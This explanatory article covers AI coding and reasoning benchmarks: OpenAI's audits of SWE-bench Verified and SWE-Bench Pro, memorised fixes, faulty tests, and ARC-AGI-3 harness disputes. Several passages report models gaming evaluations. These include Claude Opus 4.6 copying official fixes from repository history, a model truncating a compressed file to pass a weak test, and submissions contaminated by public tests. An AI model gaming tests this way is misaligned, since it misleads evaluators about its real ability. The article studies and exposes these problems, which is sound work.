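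## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: leaked answers and faulty tests

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for a wrong answer, but programming benchmarks can be stricter because the evaluator can run the code a model writes. SWE-bench (2023) is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and AI companies often quote scores on two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, when they launch a model. OpenAI recommended both but withdrew its support for each in 2026, after its audits found faulty tests in both and evidence that models had memorised some of the fixes.

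### A bug report, a repository and unseen tests

Every SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a fault on GitHub, the website where the projects keep their code, and a programmer wrote a fix and tests for it. Each task pairs the user's report with the repository (the project's files and the record of changes to them) as it stood before the fix.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the harness then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The fix must pass every test in both groups, and the model isn't shown any of the tests while it works.

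These grading tests are hidden only from the model, and only during the run. The tasks, fixes and tests are all public, and the fixes and tests were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. Withholding the tests stops a model from writing code that satisfies only them, but it doesn't keep the answers out of training data. Kaggle entrants, by contrast, had no way to look up the private labels.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Some had vague descriptions, and others had tests that could pass or fail depending on the computer's setup. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

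### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently across 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

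They found material flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had assorted problems.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of Pylint draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that it ignored type hints, the notes that tell a reader what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagram to include them. A correct solution can fail in this way:

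1. The model changes the drawing code so that it reads the hints, and the diagrams come out as the user wanted.
2. The original programmer had put this work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it.
3. The harness runs the test file on the model's version. Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before it reaches any test in the file.
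4. The model gets no credit for the task.

A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite fault. The original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, so if they were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Morph, a company that sells AI coding services, lists a score of 95.0%, or 475 tasks, for Claude Fable 5 in its collection of developers' own results. Even if the model solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82. Either many of those tasks were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had information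 that the descriptions lacked.

### Fixes recalled from training

OpenAI had already seen signs that its own model had information beyond the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a correct guess that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. That information could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark.

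To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and let it change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much the replies revealed, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the answer itself.

All three models, from three companies, reproduced material from some tasks. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out a fix to Django's login code, including a condition that wasn't in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the lines of code below it. Those lines were in Astropy until the fix removed them, so this is partly memory of the project's source code. Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's identification number and replied with details of the task's description and the exact change to the code.

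OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The examples are good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce or how many points this added to its score. The audit therefore does not show which company's scores gained most from exposure.

Faulty tests make such memories more valuable. Suppose a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, the tests reject a correct solution with probability r, and they accept a wrong one with probability a. Then

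score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models correctly solve 80% and 70% of the tasks, and that the tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones. The models score 66% and 59%, so the faulty tests shrink a 10-point lead to 7 points but keep the order. Now suppose the weaker model has memorized many of the function names that the tests require, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct solutions. Its score rises to 69.5%, above the stronger model's 66%, though it is no better at programming.

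### SWE-Bench Pro and its three parts

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which also made GSM1k. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. The tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Their official solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

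One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The model has to make the site look up a book's details in Google Books when Amazon has none. To prevent failures like the one in Pylint, Scale's staff added a list of requirements, such as what to do if Google Books returns more than one match, and gave the names of the functions that the tests would call. Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

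Scale divided the tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks | Does Scale publish scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Anyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | Scale | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scale | Yes |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) argues that AI companies will probably leave such code out of their training data because of the legal complications. But the code is still on the web, and a licence can't stop a company from training on it. When OpenAI repeated its questioning with SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, though much less, and no model reproduced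 a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes footnotes from later launch announcements in which both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What a gap between the parts can show

Scale uses the held-out part to check for overfitting, and built it in the same way as the public part and from similar projects. The comparison is less reliable than Kaggle's because Scale assigned whole projects to each part instead of splitting the tasks at random, and projects vary widely in difficulty. On some projects, every model that Deng and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved more than half.

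If a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the difference between its average over 11 projects and its average over 12 others will have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1/11 + 1/12), or about 6 points. Chance could easily explain a gap smaller than that. Outsiders can't measure the gap because Scale doesn't publish held-out scores.

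They can compare the public part with the commercial part. The table combines scores on the public part from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's online leaderboard, with scores on the commercial part that Morph copied from Scale in September 2026. Scale ran these four models in the same harness on both parts. The margins of error are at the 95% confidence level, and those for the drop assume that the errors in the two scores are independent.

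| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Startup code may be harder, but greater difficulty alone would usually lower similar models' scores by about the same amount, as on the rebuilt ImageNet. GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's, possibly because its training data included more of the public code. But the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, and it is the largest difference among the six possible pairs of models. The two models may also differ in how well they handle the languages and frameworks that startups use.

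Comparisons across older entries can be very misleading because Scale changed its limits. Morph compares GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%, a gap of 27 points. The commercial score is for medium reasoning effort, while the public score comes from a run at high effort without the $2 cost cap that Deng and colleagues used elsewhere. At medium effort and with the cap, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public part, so the like-for-like gap is probably closer to 8 points.

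The highest scores on SWE-Bench Pro are 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, both reported by Anthropic, according to Morph. Neither model appears on Scale's public or commercial leaderboard, so the scores can't be checked there.

### One model, several scores

Developers usually report results from their own harness. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex, while Scale measured 41.0%. Both figures are for the public tasks, so contamination can't explain the difference.

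*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), helps explain such gaps. CAIS ran all models in Terminus-2, a plain harness in which the model can only type commands, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The table compares GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, with Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks.

| Who ran the test, and how | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
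|---|---|---|
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| CAIS, Codex | 54.7 | not tested |
| Scale Labs, mini-swe-agent | 59.1 | 51.9 |
| The model's developer | 57.7 | 53.4 |

Claude leads by 6 points in CAIS's shared harness and trails by 7 in Scale's. Both used the same tasks, so chance in the choice of tasks doesn't explain the swing. OpenAI's smaller models depended even more on the harness. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in Codex. But a developer's own harness doesn't always give the highest score. GPT-5.4 did slightly better in Scale's test than in OpenAI's.

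Scale's leaderboard doesn't test all models under the same conditions either. According to its footnotes, some results come from mini-swe-agent and others from a different harness, and some models had only 50 turns and a limited budget while the rest had 250 turns and no spending limit. The budget alone can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks with a $2 cap and 42.7% in the run Deng and colleagues report without the cap.

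### The July 2026 audit

In eight months, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading nearby code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public part. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and between them found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

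The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. They agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Some tests are too strict and demand details that the instructions don't give.
- Some instructions omit behaviour that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably guess.
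- Some tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- Some instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, where the instructions called for one space but the test required two. Morph reports a similar complaint about Navidrome, a music server. The instructions say to return an empty value, but the official test requires an object with the ID "1". The official solution passes only because it doesn't follow the instructions, so a model that follows them fails.

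Scale's human-written requirements had reduced such problems but not removed them. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change to their own project, so they had no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

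Part of the explanation is that weak tests make some broken tasks easier to pass than they should be. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. That still leaves at least 36 broken tasks in which the model had to satisfy a strict, unstated or contradictory demand.

A model can sometimes guess what the test expects from the surrounding code, because programmers tend to name functions and format messages the same way throughout a project. It may also remember the official solution from training, or find it while being tested. OpenAI's figures don't show how often each of these happened.

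*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at weak tests, using 4,487 passing solutions from five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent compared each solution with the task's instructions and wrote new tests for requirements the solution might have missed. A new test counted only if the official solution passed it, and a second agent checked that the instructions asked for the behaviour being tested.

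By this standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions violated a requirement. In one case, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. The model cut off the end of the file, which made it smaller but unreadable.

Counting these solutions as failures lowered the overall success rate across five benchmarks from 50.6% to 33.2%. This correction could only lower the rate, because Yao and colleagues did not look for correct solutions that the original tests had wrongly rejected. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. According to Morph, Datacurve found that the graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these rates are right, the average model's score is too low. Yao and colleagues also found solutions in DeepSWE that passed without meeting the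 requirements. A project's maintainers might still reject a solution that passes.

### Answers that the model finds while working

A model can also find the answer during the test, even if its training data didn't contain it. The harness gives the model a copy of the project's repository, which normally includes a history of changes. If the organiser forgets to remove the changes made after the bug report, that copy contains the official fix. A model with internet access might instead find the fix in the current version of the project online.

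This has happened on SWE-Bench Pro. Morph cites a March 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, took the answer from the project's history in 21% of 100 tasks. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week. Scale has not said which version of mini-swe-agent it used for its leaderboard, so the effect on those scores is unknown. Datacurve marked Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as having cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

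The fixes are simple in principle. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes all history after the original report and gives the model no network access. CAIS replaces the history with a single starting point and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other routes. Keeping the tasks secret would not solve this, because a private project's history can contain the answer too.

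For this reason, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The change in ranking doesn't measure cheating, because the tasks changed too.

### OpenAI's interest and Scale's response

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, and a rival was ahead at the time of each audit. The 80.9% record on SWE-bench Verified matches the score Morph lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Morph lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Morph's highest score for an OpenAI model is 64.6%, far below Claude Fable 5's.

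OpenAI's conclusions are still worth taking seriously, because SWE-bench Verified was its own project and anyone can check the published examples against the public code. The overall count of broken tasks is less well supported, because OpenAI did not release its verdict on each one.

Scale does not mention the audit on its leaderboard page. Its closest response is a new version of the public part, which Morph dates to 22 September 2026 and which has 642 "validated" tasks, 89 fewer than before. The model now works offline, and grading happens in a fresh copy of the environment. These changes should prevent some of the cheating described above.

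If the 642 tasks all come from the original 731, Scale has kept at least 111 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents judged broken. It may have repaired them or disagreed that they were broken. Scale reports that the official solutions now pass all 642 tasks, but this is weak evidence that the tests aren't too strict. The official Pylint solution, for example, passes its test because it contains the function the test requires.

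### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a rule for cases like these: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would have to publish several things with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
- any names or other details that the tests require but the instructions omit
- the steps taken to prevent leaks, and the uncertainty that remains
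- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if part of the benchmark is more reliable than the rest

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without the label for each task. With those labels, anyone could recalculate old scores without the broken tasks. The broken tasks could also help reveal leaked answers, a kind of warning that CapBencher creates on purpose. If a test demands two spaces where the instructions call for one, a model that hasn't seen the answers should rarely pass, so a high pass rate on such tasks would suggest that the model had seen the answers.

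A second score on cleaner tasks could introduce a new bias, depending on how auditors chose the tasks to review. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Dropping the 82 flawed ones would remove many of o3's failures but few of its successes, which would probably help o3 and similar models more than a rival that fails on different tasks. Auditors can avoid this bias by reviewing every task or a random sample.

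These audits take considerable work. With six engineers per task, the February audit required at least 828 separate reviews, and the human part of the July audit required 1,430. AI agents can now do much of the searching for faults, although they found fewer than the engineers did.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but published nothing about the tasks or how it vetted them. A company could keep such tasks secret and still disclose how many it reviewed, how many it removed and why.

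A request to Scale in September 2026 illustrates what a detailed record can reveal. According to Morph, someone who had submitted a result of 570 out of 731 asked Scale not to publish it. The score, 78.0%, would have beaten the leader on Scale's public board by more than 16 points. The submitter explained that seven solutions had been written after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that the records for 371 tasks contained traces of the public tests or of later versions of the projects.

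## ARC Prize: hidden tasks and the choice of harness

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, writes its own tasks and keeps many of them secret, whereas the SWE-bench tasks were already on the web before they became a benchmark. François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 and founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop in 2024. The benchmarks test how well a model works out rules it hasn't seen before, so a task is of little use once a model has seen it.

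In 2026, however, ARC Prize's biggest dispute was about the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same hidden games, depending mainly on what the harness let it keep from one move to the next.

### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the model has two attempts to make the same change to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

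In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair is black except for a few coloured cells. In the second grid, every blue cell gains orange cells above, below and on both sides, and every red cell gains yellow cells at its four corners. Cells of other colours are unchanged. The puzzle has no written instructions, so the model has to infer these rules from the examples.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has several levels and is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the controls or the goal.

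In the game ar25, moving a blue object three cells to the left makes an orange one move three cells to the right, as if there were a mirror between them. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 worked out this rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, never stated the rule and needed 136 actions.

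The score depends on how few actions the model uses. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap that limits the bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last makes up 5/15. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then it could earn only about 4% for finishing.

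ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it without having seen it before. But OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's human testers would have averaged 48% on the public games.

### Who sees which games

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing people the format |
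| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and potentially the companies whose servers run the models | Testing commercial models |
| Private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | The ARC Prize competition on Kaggle |

Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games there to test them. It can keep the private games under its own control because competition entries can run offline.

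ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lists two main defences for the semi-private set. The first is an agreement with each company not to retain data from the test, which depends on the company honouring it and configuring its servers correctly. The second is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, replacing tasks that have passed through many companies' servers. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

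ARC Prize also turns off web search during tests because a search query could put a hidden task on the web. It tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and it publishes a model's results within 30 days of the model's release. These rules make it harder for a company to test many private variants and reveal only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy is that no donor gets access to the hidden tasks.

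Measures to keep test puzzles from leaking can also affect scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built on commercial models that solved 76.1% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. For the semi-private test, ARC Prize used OpenAI's no-retention mode, which prevented the model from calling tools. Land lists this as one likely reason for the lower score, along with instability on OpenAI's servers during the run and the ordinary difficulty of new puzzles.

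Repeated scoring can also make hidden tasks less reliable as a test. This was a risk for ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks, on which ARC Prize had returned roughly 10,000 scores by 2024. For the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which drew 15,154 entries, ARC Prize used 120 semi-private tasks for the live scores and a separate 120 for the final ranking.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those. ARC Prize warns in its policy that if the gap narrows over time, the hidden tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

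The comparison works best if the two sets are equally hard, which ARC Prize has struggled to achieve. In 2024, its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks seemed easier than the private ones. ARC Prize could not tell whether the cause was contamination, overfitting, the small number of tasks or a real difference in difficulty.

ARC Prize gives conflicting accounts of whether the public or hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder. Its technical report describes the public games as intentionally easier, and the scores up to July fit that description. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. But in its testing policy, as it stood in late November 2026, ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set and expects higher scores on the hidden ones.

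For ARC Prize to accept an outside entry, the policy also requires the two scores to differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict for a test of 120 puzzles. The standard error of a score near 73% is about 4 points, so chance variation in the hidden set alone would put an honest entry outside the limit nearly half the time. Land's gap of 3.2 points is just outside it. The 15-point limit is loose enough that an entry with a moderate leak could meet it.

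### Knowledge overfitting

A model can be well prepared for a hidden test without having seen any of its tasks. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge overfitting" and believe it has affected ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends puzzles to models as grids of whole numbers, and its prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours. In the software that displays the puzzles to people, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. Gemini's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", so the model had almost certainly learned this colour code in training.

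This suggests that Gemini's training data contained enough ARC material for the model to recognise the format from the numbers alone. It isn't evidence that Gemini had seen a hidden puzzle, because the code appears in public ARC material.

The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 describes how a developer could go much further. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to include close matches for many of the hidden ones. Competitors have openly used generated puzzles. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on them and scored 24% on the private set.

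This is a form of training on the test task. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much it raised commercial models' scores or tell whether the companies intended it. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule, so although the Gemini example is strong evidence that the model was familiar with ARC, it is weak evidence that the score was too high.

ARC Prize responded by making the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. It also kept most of the games hidden. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. To test novelty, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

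These differences limit how much practice on the public games can help, but they make public and hidden scores harder to compare. A model may score lower on the hidden games because they are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar.

The public games are a poor guide to general ability. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses it to plan. They reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the higher score, which also favours lucky runs.

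*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports scores close to the maximum on the public games, and treats this as saturation of the public set only. Two of the models tested were released after the games and may have been trained on material about them. The prompt omitted the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model might still recognise a game from its screens.

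### One interface for every model

At launch, ARC Prize tested every commercial model with the same short prompt and no extra tools. It described this as testing without a harness, although software still had to pass screens and actions back and forth. All the leading models scored below 1%.

ARC Prize based the rule on an experiment with harnesses. It paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such gains measured the designers' ingenuity more than the model's intelligence.

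Even a minimal interface suited some models better than others. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so they could use it to keep notes. Several models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, but GPT and Gemini models usually replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so left no notes.

In June 2026, ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite notes. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The leaderboard then contained results from two prompts, so the older GPT and Gemini scores may be too low.

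### The two settings that tripled Sol's score

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the harness.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Suppose that on its twelfth move in the game ar25, a model works out that the orange object mirrors the blue one and plans its next five moves. If its reply contains only "ACTION1", then on the thirteenth move it can see the past screens and actions but not the rule or the plan, so it has to work them out again.

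The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 past screens. A model that needed 136 actions for one level would have lost its early observations well before the end.

OpenAI changed both behaviours with two features of its own API. One kept the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

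OpenAI stood to benefit from this result and could run the experiment only on the public games. It reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so the contribution of each is unclear. But the new harness contained no hints about the games, unlike the harnesses that ARC Prize had objected to. OpenAI already used the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

### Astra on both harnesses

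In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes testing the model with two harnesses when OpenAI released it in September. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing memory. For Astra, these were the two settings from July, which preserve the model's private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read and compact long conversations.

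The table shows the results on the semi-private games at each effort setting, with the total cost of each run to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapter (%) | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
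| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

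The maximum effort setting was the cheapest on both harnesses, although costs usually rise with effort. This is probably because a model that understands a game early needs fewer moves to finish it. Averaged over 55 games, the best standard run cost about $475 per game and the best adapter run about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

On the standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. With no private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At the low setting, it may have done that thinking in private and lost it after each move. If so, the adapter's large advantage at the "none" setting probably came from compaction, since there was little private reasoning to preserve. A run with only compaction or only preserved reasoning would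 test this, but ARC Prize has not published one.

### Which harness is fairer?

The main argument for the standard harness is that it separates a model's performance from the effect of the software its maker has built around it. If each company uses its own memory system, a gap between two scores could come from the models or from the memory systems. A shared interface removes that uncertainty and lets outsiders read every note a model carries forward. ARC Prize also believes a general intelligence should be able to work under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down.

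*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which builds on ARC-AGI-3, is similarly strict about the information a test gives an agent. It treats a test as different even if only the game description changes or images are removed, and it keeps these details fixed when comparing agents.

OpenAI defends its own settings as the ones its customers use. The company trains its models to build on earlier reasoning, so discarding it tests them under conditions they were not trained for. Any developer can turn these settings on. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 predicted that general ideas from harnesses would become part of commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

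The human comparison also supports OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize aims to give people and models the same test, and people, though they had no notepad, could remember a rule they had just worked out when they made their next move.

The standard harness is therefore not entirely neutral, because it rewards models that write useful notes in their visible replies, a habit that depends partly on how a company trained them. The shared prompt on the Open LLM Leaderboard had the same weakness. But providers' harnesses can't replace the standard one for comparing models, because each company's is different. They are better suited to buyers who want to know what a product can do.

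ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and companies' own adapters, and labels which is which. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 49.8%, Faisal reports. With their own companies' adapters, they scored 100% and 97.5%. The gap between them was 20.5 points on the standard harness but only 2.5 with the adapters, partly because both adapter scores were at or near the maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

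Neither of these harnesses lets the model write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which does. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no comparable tools.

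### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misleads

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology site's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses.

The published scores for the two models fit into a table with one important gap.

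| Model | Standard harness, semi-private (%) | Standard harness, public (%) | OpenAI's features, semi-private (%) | OpenAI's features, public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 13.3 | not published | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | not compared here | 99.9 | not compared here |

Only the first column compares both models on the same games with the same harness, and it shows a gain of 55 points. The popular comparison shows a gain of 92 points, and the extra 37 come from moving Astra to a different harness.

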